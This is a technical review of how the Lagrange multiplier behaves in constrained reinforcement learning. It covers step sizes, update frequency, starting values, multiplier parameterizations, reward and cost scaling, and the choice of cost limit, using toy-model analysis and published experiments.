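### Speed depends on more than the learning rates

How fast the policy and the multiplier λ move depends on how many updates each gets as well as on their learning rates. Simsir and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian with learning rates of 0.0003 for the policy and 0.035 for the multiplier on every task, but an epoch had 2,048 environment steps on most velocity tasks and 20,000 on the navigation tasks. With up to 40 passes over the data in batches of 64, the policy could take up to 1,280 steps per multiplier update on those velocity tasks and 12,500 on the navigation tasks. The navigation runs had only 150 epochs, so if Adam moves λ by about 0.035 per update, as in SafePO, λ could not get much above 5 by the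 end.

Some algorithms set this number directly as a multiplier delay. Feasible Actor-Critic, for example, makes six policy updates per multiplier update. In the toy problem, the policy step is again 0.25, so each policy update halves the distance between x and its best value for the current λ. The table shows how the delay changes the largest dual step that avoids oscillation and the largest that still lets the run settle.

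| Policy steps per dual update | Largest dual step without oscillation | Largest dual step that settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 1.9 | 4.0 |

For short delays, the results depend on the multiplier's average movement per policy step, so doubling the delay from 1 to 2 allows a dual step twice as large. With a delay of 12 steps, the policy has almost settled before the next dual step, and waiting longer only slows the run down. A very large dual step becomes more dangerous with a long delay (last column), because the policy responds fully to each exaggerated value of λ.

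A multiplier with a higher learning rate can still move more slowly if it is updated less often. In the SAC baseline, the learning rate for the multiplier λ is 0.0001 on the Circle tasks, ten times the rate on the Goal tasks. But the program updates λ once per completed episode on Circle and once per gradient step on Goal, and a run of 3 million environment steps has 3,000 episodes and about 750,000 gradient steps. The optimizer, Adam, changes the logarithm of λ by roughly the learning rate at each update. Taken literally, these settings let λ change by about a third over a whole Circle run and by a factor on the order of 1,000 over a Goal run.

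Simsir and colleagues tuned the dual step of their own method separately for each task, from 0.002 on the hopper to 0.12 on the humanoid. They attribute the high value of 0.1 on the swimmer to infrequent updates, since the multiplier λ changes only when an episode finishes and the swimmer's episodes never end early. This is probably only part of the reason. The method subtracts βλ times a predicted risk from the reward, where β is a fixed coefficient set to 0.025 for the swimmer and 1.5 for the half-cheetah. The half-cheetah's dual step is only 0.01, but for the same relative excess its penalty weight βλ grows six times as fast per update as the swimmer's.

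### Which cost enters the dual update

The program also has to estimate the current cost. Averaging over past episodes makes the estimate less noisy but also less current. Simsir and colleagues average over the last 10 batches of completed episodes. This reduces independent errors of about 20 per batch to about 6, but some of the costs come from policies that are nine updates old. The multiplier therefore keeps reacting to a violation for some time after the policy has corrected it.

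Zhang et al. and Ganai et al. instead use a cost critic, which lets the program update λ before an episode finishes. However, the dual update then pushes the critic's estimate toward the limit, and the true cost may be different. If the limit is 25 and the critic underestimates cost by 20 percent, λ settles when the true cost is about 31, and changing the step size cannot correct this.

Critics usually estimate discounted cost, which also affects how fast λ moves. At a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps corresponds to a discounted total of about 2.5. Excesses over the cost limit shrink by the same factor of ten, so with plain gradient steps λ moves ten times more slowly at the same learning rate.

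Critics can also fail badly. In one SAC run, Simsir and colleagues saw the cost critic's estimate fall to about −800, although the true value had to lie between 0 and 100. The policy was trained to minimize λ times this estimate, which pushed it toward actions whose cost the critic underestimated the most, and the return collapsed. They fixed this by keeping the estimate from going below zero. That run updated the multiplier from measured episode costs. Updating it from the critic's estimate would have driven it toward zero, because the agent would have appeared extremely safe.

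For their own method, which also uses measured costs, Simsir and colleagues prove a simple bound. Their dual update divides the excess by the limit d. As long as λ never reaches its cap, the average cost figure over N updates is at most:

d + d(λ_max − λ0) / (η_λ N)

If the cost limit is 25 and the multiplier starts at zero and is capped at 10, the average cost can exceed the limit by up to 16.7 with a dual step of 0.005 and 3,000 updates. A dual step of 0.1 lowers this bound to 2.5 with only 1,000 updates. The bound depends on the step size and the number of updates only through their product, so a user who halves the update frequency has to double the step size to keep it the same. The bound applies to the cost figure used in the update, so with a biased critic it would limit the estimated cost but not the true cost.

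## Starting value and form of the multiplier

The starting value λ0 sets how far the multiplier has to travel. With plain gradient steps, and as long as λ stays above zero, that distance determines the net excess cost over a run of N updates:

λ_N − λ0 = η_λ × (sum of the N excesses)

In the toy problem, λ has to end at 4. With a dual step of 1, the excesses add up to 4 if λ starts at 0 and to 1 if it starts at 3. If λ starts at 5, they add up to −1 because the robot drives too slowly at first, which also loses reward. The robot ends at the same speed in all three cases, so in theory the starting value λ0 matters only early in training. Belouadah and colleagues varied λ0 in real training runs of PPO-Lagrangian and their own method, CSPO.

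### A correction that acts only above the limit

CSPO stands for constraint-sensitive policy optimization. It builds on the smallest change in the policy's parameters that would bring cost back to the limit. Let g be the excess cost as a function of the parameters θ, and ∇g its gradient. If g were a straight line near the current policy, this smallest change would be:

Δθ = −(g / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g

Its length is g/‖∇g‖, so a steep cost function calls for a short step and a flat one for a long step. Removing the whole excess at once would be too aggressive with noisy estimates, so CSPO aims for a fraction α between 0 and 1. It does this by adding a squared penalty on the excess to the training objective. The policy update then uses an effective multiplier:

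λ_eff = λ + α [g]₊ / (‖∇g‖² + ε)

Here [g]₊ is the amount by which cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The program computes ‖∇g‖² once per epoch, then clips and smooths the resulting weight. It re-estimates g during the policy updates, so the correction can shrink within an epoch as cost falls, whereas λ changes only at the next dual update.

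In the toy problem ∇g is 1, so above the limit λ_eff is λ + α(x − 1). The added term is the proportional term of a PI update, except that it acts only during violations. At λ = 0, a settled policy drives at 2.74 with α = 0.3 and at 2.40 with α = 0.85, compared with 3 without the correction. At λ = 4, it drives at the limit of 1 for every α, because the correction is zero there. Belouadah and colleagues prove more generally that CSPO keeps the first-order solutions of the original constrained problem.

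The correction doesn't change the formula for the net excess, however. With α = 0.85, each violation in the toy problem is smaller, but λ also rises more slowly, so the excesses still add up to 4. With plain dual steps, CSPO can reduce the total violation only by preventing the cost from oscillating around the limit.

Belouadah and colleagues set α to 0.3 for their four navigation tasks and 0.85 for their five locomotion tasks, where they expect sudden, large violations. On PointGoal, a larger α restored safety faster but temporarily lowered reward. They acknowledge that the best value depends on the task. They also tried setting α to the relative excess of cost over the limit, (J_C − d)/d, capped at 1. With a limit of 25, α is then 0.2 at a cost of 30 and 1 at any cost of 50 or more. This adaptive α kept cost about as close to the limit as a fixed α did, but it did not consistently improve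 reward. CSPO adds a setting that they chose by task family, whereas PPO-Lagrangian used λ0 = 0.001 and a dual step of 0.035 on all nine tasks.

In the main comparison, with five seeds per task, CSPO returned to the limit faster than PPO-Lagrangian on every task. Its average violation lasted 3.1 epochs on PointGoal, 5.2 on the ant and 2.3 on the hopper, compared with 7.1, 14.0 and 20.7 for PPO-Lagrangian. CSPO had fewer violations on PointGoal (66 versus 112), about as many on the ant and more on PointButton. Its return was higher on eight of the nine tasks, though the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap on all but the hopper.

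Belouadah and colleagues attribute the improvement to scaling by ‖∇g‖², but their recovery times suggest that the immediate response to violations matters more. APPO (2023) also adds a squared penalty but does not scale it by the gradient, yet it recovered faster than CSPO on the ant, humanoid and half-cheetah and was only slightly slower on most other tasks.

### Four starting values and four dual step sizes

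Belouadah and colleagues trained CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian from four values of λ0 on navigation and locomotion tasks. With λ0 = 0.1, CSPO was overcautious early on, earned less reward and stayed below the cost limit. Its final returns and costs were similar for values between 0.001 and 0.05. PPO-Lagrangian was more sensitive to λ0. A large value often made the policy too cautious, and a small one could cause long periods above the limit or oscillating cost.

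They also tried four dual step sizes. These mostly changed the course of CSPO's training rather than its final performance, while PPO-Lagrangian's cost oscillated more. They describe the benefit for λ0 as "improved robustness rather than complete insensitivity". They report these experiments as learning curves without summary numbers, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

The direction of the λ0 result makes sense because the correction compensates for a multiplier that is too small, but is zero when the multiplier is too large and cost is below the limit.

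The lasting effect of λ0 = 0.1 is harder to explain. If the optimizer is Adam with a rate of 0.035, three updates are enough to bring λ from 0.1 to zero. With plain gradient steps, one update would be enough if the cost were 10 below the limit. In either case, λ could reach zero in the first 1 percent of the run.

One possible reason is that the policy became overcautious in those first epochs and stayed that way. The published objective makes this more plausible because it multiplies the cost advantage, but not the reward advantage, by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at the paper's discount factor of 0.99. If the code follows the formula, λ0 = 0.1 gives cost ten times the weight of reward in CSPO. In OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian, the same λ0 gives cost a tenth of the weight of reward. Chance differences between runs could also have contributed.

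Belouadah and colleagues discuss starting values only up to 0.1, so their experiment gives little evidence about a starting value of 1.0, which Spoor and colleagues use for PPO-Lagrangian.

### How far λ can travel in one run

The starting value λ0 can affect the final policy if it is far enough from λ*. If Adam moves λ by about 0.035 per update, λ can end at most about 17.5 away from λ0 after 500 updates. On a task with λ* = 25, a run that starts at 0.001 therefore ends with too small a penalty and a policy that still violates the limit, while a run that starts at 10 can reach λ* in 429 updates. If λ* is 4 and λ starts at 20, λ takes 458 updates to come down, so the policy is too cautious for over 90 percent of training.

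With plain gradient steps of the same nominal size, an excess of 50 moves λ by 1.75, so ten such updates cover the whole 17.5. However, λ can rise much faster than it can fall. Cost cannot be negative, so with a limit of 25, λ can fall by at most 0.875 per update, while the ant's unconstrained cost of about 944 would raise it by 32.

The optimizer in OmniSafe is a setting, which the code looks up by name in PyTorch, the machine-learning software it runs on. OmniSafe's code comments and guide write the multiplier update as a plain gradient step, so it is easy to misread which optimizer the library uses. SafePO's guide names Adam.

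The figure of 0.035 per update holds only while the excess is steady. Adam divides a running average of the excess by the square root of a running average of its square. OmniSafe sets only the optimizer's learning rate, so Adam's averages keep PyTorch's default lengths of about 10 updates for the excess and about 1,000 for its square. The longer average covers more than the whole run, so large early violations slow the multiplier for the rest of training. For example, if the excess is 100 for the first 100 updates and 10 for the next 100, λ is moving by only about 0.005 per update by update 200.

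The shorter average delays changes in the direction of λ. If cost has long been 10 below the limit and then jumps to 10 above it, the average of cost minus the limit stays negative for six updates. λ therefore starts rising only at the seventh, after 140,000 environment steps. If λ is still above zero at the jump, it keeps falling during those six updates. This delay adds to the lag that causes oscillation.

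### Ways of storing the multiplier

OmniSafe stores λ itself and clips it at zero, a form called projection. Other programs store an unrestricted number z and compute λ from it, so λ stays positive without clipping. The choice changes the effective step size. Let s be the slope of λ with respect to z. A plain gradient step contains this slope twice, once in the gradient with respect to z and once in the conversion from z back to λ. Adam largely cancels the slope in the gradient. For small steps and a steady violation:

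change in λ ≈ η_λ s² × excess (plain gradient)

change in λ ≈ η_λ s (Adam)

The slope of λ with respect to z is λ itself for the exponential form, λ = e^z, and 1 − e^(−λ) for the softplus form, λ = ln(1 + e^z). The softplus slope is close to λ when λ is small and close to 1 when λ is large. The table shows the effect for Adam at a learning rate of 0.035. Its last row covers multipliers that sum to one, where λ is the ratio of cost weight to reward weight.

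| Form | Change in λ per update | Updates from 0.001 to 4 | Updates from 1 to 4 | Updates from 20 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected | 0.035 | 115 | 86 | 458 |
| Exponential (log λ) | 0.035 λ | 237 | 40 | 46 |
| Softplus | 0.035 (1 − e^(−λ)) | 312 | 99 | 458 |
| Normalized, one constraint | 0.035 λ | 237 | 40 | 46 |

The exponential form makes λ grow by about 3.6 percent per update. From 0.001, λ takes 20 updates to reach 0.002, but at λ = 20 a single update raises it by 0.7. As a result, starting at 0.001 instead of 1 delays the multiplier by 197 updates, almost 40 percent of the run, compared with 29 updates for a projected multiplier.

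With plain gradient steps, the slow start is far worse. At a constant excess of 50, the first update from λ = 0.001 adds less than two millionths. After 500 updates λ is still only about 0.008, and around update 570 it rises sharply. If the program instead adds η_λ times the excess to log λ, without multiplying by the slope, λ grows almost sixfold per update and passes 4 after five updates. If a paper mentions only a log-space multiplier, λ could therefore take anywhere from five to more than 500 updates to pass 4.

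The listed settings for the SAC baseline of Simsir and colleagues let λ grow by only about a third over a whole run on the Circle tasks, from λ0 = 0.001 to at most about 0.00135. The predicted cost can't exceed 100, so the penalty would stay below 0.14 and the baseline would be nearly unconstrained. Unless the code differs from the listed settings, the baseline's results on these tasks are weak evidence about Lagrangian methods in general.

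Simsir and colleagues also compare against ALGD, a method for diffusion policies, and report that it updates its multiplier with Adam on log λ, starting from λ0 = 0.6931. That number is ln 2, the value of softplus at z = 0, so ALGD's code may use softplus instead.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used normalized multipliers to train simulated game characters under up to five behavioral constraints. Each constraint k has a stored number z_k, and its weight is:

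λ_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(a₀) + Σ_j e^(z_j))

The reward gets the remaining weight, so all the weights sum to one. With a single constraint, the ratio of cost weight to reward weight is e^(z − a₀), so this form matches the exponential one in the table. Normalization keeps the policy updates bounded. When Roy and colleagues imposed an impossible constraint, unnormalized multipliers grew until training collapsed. PPO-Lagrangian also bounds the weights by dividing by 1 + λ, as documented in OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms*, but λ itself can still grow in equal steps.

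The drawback of normalized weights is that every constraint competes with the reward. With all five constraints active, Roy and colleagues' agent learned to satisfy them but failed at its main task of reaching a goal. They solved this by adding a constraint that the agent reach the goal in 99 percent of episodes, and by giving the reward the larger of its own weight and that constraint's weight.

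Any of these forms can have a cap. Simsir and colleagues cap λ at 10 in their own method and at 100 in the SAC baseline. A cap below λ* leaves the final policy's cost above the limit, but a cap much too high offers little protection against overshoot. A projected multiplier that falls by 0.035 per update takes 172 updates to drop from 10 to 4 and 2,743 to drop from 100 to 4.

The exponential form also needs a positive start, because multiplication can't move λ away from zero. Wang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start λ at a lower bound, λ_min. They limit the average thruster power of simulated underwater vehicles, and their controllers used less power than two PPO baselines in all twelve combinations of vehicle and task. They call the approach "tuning-free" because it needs no search for a penalty weight, but they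 did not test the effects of λ_min, the cap and the dual step, which the user still has to choose. They describe a log-space multiplier but print an update that adds to λ directly, so readers can't tell from the formula alone how fast λ moves.

### Starting values in published code and experiments

Published starting values range from 0 to about 1. The table includes FSRL, another open-source library for safe reinforcement learning, and FOCOPS, a 2020 method that Belouadah and colleagues used as a baseline.

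| Source | λ0 | Form or update rule | Dual step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stooke and colleagues | 0 | Integral, PI or PID | 0.0001 to 0.1 |
| FSRL | 0 | PID | 0.0005 (K_I) |
| Simsir and colleagues, own method | 0 | Projected, capped at 10 | 0.002 to 0.12, on relative excess |
| Simsir and colleagues, SAC on Circle | 0.001 | Log λ, capped at 100 | 0.0001 |
| SafePO, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.001 | Adam | 0.035 |
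| Belouadah and colleagues, CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian | 0.001 | Projected | 0.035 |
| Belouadah and colleagues, FOCOPS | 1.0 | Primal-dual | 0.01 |
| Spoor and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian | 1.0 | Primal-dual | 0.035 |
| Roy and colleagues | about 1 (ratio) | Normalized | 0.03 or 0.00005 |

Roy and colleagues list a starting value of 0.02 for z, so the multiplier itself does not start near zero. If a₀ is zero, each constraint starts with slightly more weight than the reward.

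The effect of starting λ at 0 also depends on the update rule. FSRL's default gain for the proportional term is 0.05, so an excess of 50 immediately adds 2.5 to λ. The integral term adds only 0.025 at that update, so without the proportional term, the same violation would have to last for 100 updates before λ reached 2.5.

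## Multiplying the reward by ten: the relative scale of reward and cost

A published starting value or step size for λ is hard to interpret without the units of reward and cost, because λ* scales with the reward. Stooke and colleagues measured the effect of changing the rewards while keeping the multiplier's settings fixed.

### Three reward scales on one task

Agents were trained on PointGoal1 with every reward multiplied by ρ = 0.1, 1 or 10. In every run, the cost limit was 25 and the multiplier λ followed a PI update with K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1. Cost, return and λ changed very differently during training at the three scales. The values of λ were almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, as expected if each tenfold increase in reward requires a tenfold larger multiplier. However, λ had not yet reached its full value at ρ = 10.

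They then repeated the runs with a correction that multiplies the cost gradient by:

β = ‖∇J‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

β is the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. With β, the learning curves nearly coincided, even though the largest rewards were 100 times the smallest. Stooke and colleagues got similar results on PointGoal1 with the integral term alone, and on DoggoGoal2.

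The problem also arises even when no one rescales a task, because unconstrained returns on the ant velocity task are over 200 times those on the Point robot's Goal task. Spoor and colleagues found that return generally rises more steeply with allowed cost on velocity tasks than on navigation tasks, and they attribute this to the different scales of return and cost.

### A scaling law from the toy problem

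Take the toy robot again, with reward 6x − x², cost x and a limit of 1. Multiply the reward by ρ, and multiply both the cost and the limit by κ. The best speed is still 1. With policy speed a and multiplier speed b, plain gradient updates now give:

x′ = a[ρ(6 − 2x) − κλ]

λ′ = bκ(x − 1)

Both rates are zero at x = 1 and λ* = 4ρ/κ. Let y = x − 1 be the excess in the original units. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives:

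y″ + 2aρ y′ + abκ² y = 0

The friction is now 2aρ and the stiffness abκ², so the system oscillates when b/a exceeds (ρ/κ)². At ρ = 10 the multiplier can be up to 100 times as fast as the policy without oscillation, and at ρ = 0.1 it has to be at least 100 times slower. A hundredfold change in reward therefore changes the threshold by a factor of 10,000. Larger rewards speed up the policy and also reduce the effect of each unit of λ relative to the reward.

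### When the optimizer sets its own step length

Optimizers such as Adam largely keep larger rewards from speeding up the policy, because multiplying the whole gradient by ten barely changes their steps. In the toy problem this amounts to dividing the policy's equation by ρ. Let μ = κλ/ρ be the multiplier expressed in the original units, so that its target is 4 at every scale. Then:

x′ = a(6 − 2x − μ)

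μ′ = (bκ²/ρ)(x − 1)

The threshold becomes b/a = ρ/κ². Multiplying the reward by ten now has exactly the same effect as dividing the dual step size by ten. Consistent with this, additional runs by Stooke and colleagues showed the same dynamics in three uncorrected settings with K_I/ρ = 0.01: K_I = 0.1 with ρ = 10, K_I = 0.01 with ρ = 1, and K_I = 0.001 with ρ = 0.1. Under the law for plain gradients, these settings would have had different amounts of friction.

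The table applies this version to a robot that starts at a standstill with λ = 0 and a = b = 1.

| Reward scale ρ | λ* | Highest cost | Summed violation | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.83 | 0.62 | yes |
| 1 | 4 | 2.47 | 4 | no |
| 10 | 40 | 2.86 | 40 | no |

After cost first reaches the limit, λ takes about 45 units of training time to come within 10 percent of its target at ρ = 10, compared with about 4 at ρ = 1. A run that ends early therefore finishes with too small a penalty, as happened in the experiment. To keep the same dynamics, a user would have to multiply λ0, K_I, K_P and K_D by ρ.

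Cost units enter the equation for μ twice, which is why it contains κ². Suppose a programmer counts each unsafe step as 2 instead of 1 and raises the limit from 25 to 50. Each unit of λ now penalizes an unsafe step twice as heavily, and each dual update moves λ twice as far because the measured excess has doubled. The penalty therefore grows four times as fast, although the task has not changed. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) also describes how larger cost values make λ grow faster, which increases the penalty. If Adam updates the multiplier, the size of the excess largely cancels and cost units enter only once.

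Stooke and colleagues scaled the cost by one tenth in their runs. By the same reasoning, this reduces the effect of a given K_I by a factor of 100 if the scaling applies to both the policy update and the excess, but only by a factor of 10 if it applies to one of them.

### What λ means under gradient balancing

The factor β is proportional to ρ/κ, so it cancels both scales in the policy update, which explains why the corrected curves nearly coincided. However, the dual update still uses the raw excess of cost over the limit, so multiplying both by ten would make λ move ten times as fast. The experiment could not show this effect because it varied only the reward.

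Stooke and colleagues point out that β pushes λ* toward 1, which makes 1 an obvious starting value for λ, but they kept λ0 = 0. Spoor and colleagues used β in all their runs, including a sweep of fixed multipliers, so that updates of λ would have "a fixed meaning both within and across tasks".

With u = λ/(1 + λ), the balanced policy update is:

(1 − u)∇J − uβ∇J_C

The reward part has length (1 − u)‖∇J‖, and β gives the cost part length u‖∇J‖. The policy can stop changing only where the two parts cancel, which requires them to have equal length. Either the reward gradient is zero, or u = 1/2 and λ = 1. With exact gradients, λ = 1 is therefore the only fixed value at which the policy can settle at a point where more risk would still bring more reward.

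For speeds below 3, the balanced toy problem is:

x′ = a(6 − 2x)(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

At a fixed λ of 0.9, the robot accelerates to its unconstrained speed of 3. At 1.1 it slows to a standstill, and at exactly 1 it keeps whatever speed it has. Without β, a fixed λ of 4 holds the robot at the limit by subtracting 4 points of reward for each unit of cost. With β, λ no longer sets this trade-off and only determines whether the robot speeds up or slows down.

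A learned multiplier can still hold the robot at the limit by moving above and below 1, but exact balancing removes the friction. Near x = 1 and λ = 1 the excess obeys:

y″ + 2ab y = 0

The friction normally comes from the falling slope of the reward, but β shrinks the penalty at the same rate as that slope. An integral-only update would therefore oscillate forever in the toy problem. A proportional term of strength c adds friction of 2ac. Averaging β over past updates also helps, because β then changes more slowly than the slope. Stooke and colleagues averaged β with 90 percent of the weight on the past, and their main experiment also had a proportional term.

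Real training is less extreme than it would be with exact balancing. Spoor and colleagues got intermediate costs with fixed multipliers, and the λ at which cost crossed a given limit varied between tasks. With exact balancing, the crossing would always be at 1. The difference is probably because the measured length of a gradient includes its sampling noise, which does not shrink along with the true gradient.

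For example, suppose the noise in the toy problem has a typical size of 6 for the reward's slope and 3 for the cost's slope. At the speed limit, β is then about √(4² + 6²)/√(1² + 3²) = 2.28, so the robot settles at the limit if λ is 4/2.28, or about 1.75. At λ = 1 it drives at a speed of 2. Collecting four times as much data per update halves the noise and lowers the λ needed to settle at the limit to 1.44. A fixed λ therefore selects a trade-off again, but that trade-off depends on the batch size as well as the task.

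Stooke and colleagues also tried a version of β based on behavior. They used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, to compare how far the policy's action probabilities would shift after an update on reward alone and after one on cost alone. This version also worked, but its curves were less uniform. One possible reason is that the KL divergence grows with the square of the step for small updates, so the ratio of the two divergences need not change in proportion to the reward scale.

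### Dividing by 1 + λ and bounding the combined value

The division by 1 + λ in OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian is also a rescaling. It changes the length of the policy update but not its direction, so λ* remains 4ρ/κ. At λ*, the weights on reward and cost in the toy problem are 1/41 and 40/41 when ρ = 10, and 5/7 and 2/7 when ρ = 0.1.

With plain gradient steps, dividing by 1 + λ reduces the mismatch. The threshold for oscillation becomes (ρ/κ)²/(1 + 4ρ/κ), which goes from about 0.007 to 2.4 across the three reward scales, a 340-fold range instead of a 10,000-fold one. But Stooke and colleagues divided by 1 + λ in all their experiments, and the curves from their uncorrected runs still differed widely, so the division evidently does little to correct for the units.

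Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, applied the same idea to the learned values in an off-policy method. They wanted robots to do a task with as little effort as possible, so they minimized cost subject to a minimum level of reward. In their formulation λ therefore multiplies the reward:

Q = [λ(Q_r − V) − Q_c] / (λ + 1)

Q_r and Q_c are the predicted future reward and cost of an action, and V is the required value. An untrained agent can't yet do the task, so λ rises early in training. The denominator keeps the combined value from exceeding the larger of its two parts in magnitude. Without it, the combined value could become very large, and Bohez and colleagues warn that actor-critic methods are especially sensitive to large swings in value. They store log λ and start it at its upper bound so that the agent first learns to do the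 task.

The units of the two signals affect how informative the weights are. In one experiment, a real robot arm had to reach a target while keeping a cube visible to a camera 95 percent of the time. The reaching and visibility signals were each at most 1 per step. The weights started entirely on visibility and ended at about 80 percent on reaching and 20 percent on visibility.

In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot's reward was measured in meters per second and its cost in watts. Bohez and colleagues trained it with a learned multiplier and also with fixed penalties between 0.0001 and 0.003 per watt. Written as weights that sum to one, these penalties put between 0.01 and 0.3 percent on power, so less than 0.3 percentage points separated too little penalty from too much. At the highest penalty, the robot stood still for every target speed from 0.1 to 0.5 meters per second.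 At the lowest, it exceeded the targets by 0.1 to 0.32 meters per second. The learned multiplier kept it within 0.05 meters per second of each target. Storing log λ probably helped, because λ then changes in proportion to its current value, however small one of the weights is.

The *Adaptive Shielding* paper replaces the cost value with a safety term that always lies between −1 and 0, but leaves the reward in its original units. The same coefficient on the safety term would therefore have far more influence on the Point robot's Goal task than on the ant velocity task.

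### Normalizing reward and cost

Another approach is to divide each signal by its own typical size. When a user turns on standardization in OmniSafe, the library subtracts the mean from the reward advantages and divides them by their standard deviation. This cancels ρ, so multiplying every reward by ten should leave PPO-Lagrangian's training almost unchanged. The code only subtracts the mean from the cost advantages, although its documentation describes the same treatment as for reward. The units of cost therefore still affect the policy update. They also affect the dual update, because OmniSafe computes the excess from the raw episode cost. Other code normalizes both signals. For example, *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a method for robot-control models that normalizes each signal within groups of attempts before combining them using λ.

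Stooke and colleagues suggest normalizing rewards and costs with running statistics as an alternative to β, but they did not test it. This normalization introduces two complications.

First, the typical size changes as the policy improves. If 5 percent of steps incur a cost of 1, the standard deviation of the cost per step is 0.22. Once the agent has reduced this to 2.5 percent, the standard deviation is 0.16. After normalization, each unsafe step then counts about 40 percent more, so λ has to fall to keep the penalty per unsafe step the same.

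The second concerns the limit, which needs the same conversion as the cost. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.156 turns an episode cost of 25 into 160. If the program compares this with an unconverted limit of 25, it will push the agent toward a true cost of about 4. Computing the excess from raw costs avoids the error but makes the dual update depend on the cost's units again.

### Dividing the excess by the budget

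Dividing the excess by the limit removes these remaining units. A cost of 50 against a limit of 25 and a cost of 100 against a limit of 50 both give a relative excess of 1. For each combination, the table shows the ratio b/a above which the toy problem oscillates, treating the normalizing factors as constants.

| Policy update | Excess in dual update | Reward × 0.1 | Original units | Reward × 10 | Cost and limit × 10 |
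|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Raw | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Optimizer normalizes its step | Raw | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Reward normalized | Raw | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Reward and cost normalized | Raw | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Reward and cost normalized | Divided by limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row no longer depends on units, but this does not make one setting right for every task. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, normalized almost everything in the table and still needed very different multipliers. They trained a Transformer, a neural network for sequences, on records of a teacher finding and then exploiting hidden tasks. The network then adapts to a new task from its own history there, without further training. Their method, A-Lag, adds a multiplier at this deployment stage. It multiplies the probability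 of each action by e^(−λĉ), where ĉ is the predicted immediate cost divided by the standard deviation of cost in the training data. After each episode it updates λ by:

λ ← λ + η (episode cost − budget) / B_max

It then clips λ to the range from 0 to λ_max. B_max is the largest budget in that environment, which is 50 in the two navigation environments and 15 in the other three. Dividing by this fixed number instead of the current budget also avoids division by zero, since budgets on the velocity tasks can be 0.

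Reward does not appear in these formulas, and the cost terms have no units. Yet λ_max was 1 in DarkRoom (a grid world with a hidden goal and obstacles), 10 in CarGoal and on the half-cheetah, and 30 in PointGoal and on the ant. To choose these bounds, Kwon and colleagues tried eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks and took the largest value up to which the final return stayed above 75 percent of its level at λ = 0. They also set the step size η equal to λ_max, so η varied thirtyfold as well. An episode that exceeds its budget by a fifth of B_max therefore raises λ by 0.2 in DarkRoom and by 6 in PointGoal.

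One probable cause is how much the trained policy's actions vary. For a continuous action with standard deviation σ and a predicted cost that rises linearly with slope g, the formula shifts the mean action by λgσ². For the same λ and g, the shift is 25 times smaller with a standard deviation of 0.1 than with 0.5. Environments also differ in how much return the agent loses when it avoids costly actions. PointGoal and CarGoal have the same budget range and similar layouts but different robots, and their bounds differ by a factor of three.

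After Kwon and colleagues set λ_max, the average multiplier peaked at 25 to 46 percent of it in every environment, so the bound provided most of the scale that the other normalizations had missed. Finding λ_max took fairly little compute because λ acts only at deployment, and one trained network can be used for all eight values. In ordinary primal-dual training, each fixed value would need its own training run.

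## Choosing the cost limit: 2,480 training runs on eight tasks

Even after normalizing the units, the user must choose the cost limit d. Spoor and colleagues tested how much the results depend on that choice. The first version of their study, from October 2025, covered four navigation tasks with the Point robot: Circle, Goal, Button and Push. A revision in March 2026 added the velocity tasks for the hopper, walker, half-cheetah and ant.

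The study trained PPO on each task with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, each about 21 percent larger than the one before. It then set cost limits of 10 and 25 for each navigation task and 25 and 400 for each velocity task. At each limit, it trained with three methods: the fixed multiplier that best suited the limit, the ordinary gradient update of PPO-Lagrangian, and a PI update. With ten seeds per configuration, this makes 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs. Each run lasted 35 million steps, or 1,750 multiplier updates at 20,000 steps per epoch. The whole study would take 148 days on a 16-core computer.

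The reported returns and costs are averages over the last 5 percent of training, about 87 epochs. A run whose cost still oscillates at the end can therefore meet the limit on average while many of its policies exceed it.

### From λ-profiles to a frontier

Spoor and colleagues first plotted final return and final cost against the fixed multiplier λ, and they call this plot a λ-profile. Both curves generally fall as λ grows. The value of λ where the cost curve crosses the limit is an estimate of λ*. At a limit of 25, the estimates ranged from 0.73 on Push to 4.33 on Button. At a limit of 10, the estimate for Button was 7.95.

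Another plot of the same runs puts cost on one axis and return on the other. A policy lies on the Pareto frontier if no other policy has a higher return at the same or lower cost. The curve through the trained policies is an empirical frontier, because it includes only policies that training produced.

The slope of the frontier at d measures how restrictive the limit is. In the toy problem, tightening the limit from 1 to 0.9 lowers the reward by 0.41, tightening it from 2.9 to 2.8 lowers the reward by 0.03, and any limit above 3 does not lower the reward at all. A user can't tell from d alone which of these cases applies.

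Slopes are hard to compare between tasks, though, because they have units. Spoor and colleagues conclude from the steeper frontiers of the velocity tasks that these tasks have more restrictive constraints than the navigation tasks. A rough check with their own results shows that, relative to return, the limit restricts Goal far more than the walker. On the walker, return rose from 2,669 at a cost of 3.0 to 3,128 at a cost of 22.6, or about 23 points per unit of cost. On Goal, it rose from 6.6 at a cost of 9.1 to 22.8 at a cost of 25.5, or about 1 point per unit. Tightening a limit of 25 by 5 would thus reduce return by about 4 percent on the walker and about 21 percent on Goal.

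### Three shapes of frontier

Spoor and colleagues single out three frontiers. Circle's is steep below a cost of about 20 and much flatter above it, like the toy problem's. Button's has a roughly constant slope. The hopper's is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter between 25 and 300, and steep again above 300.
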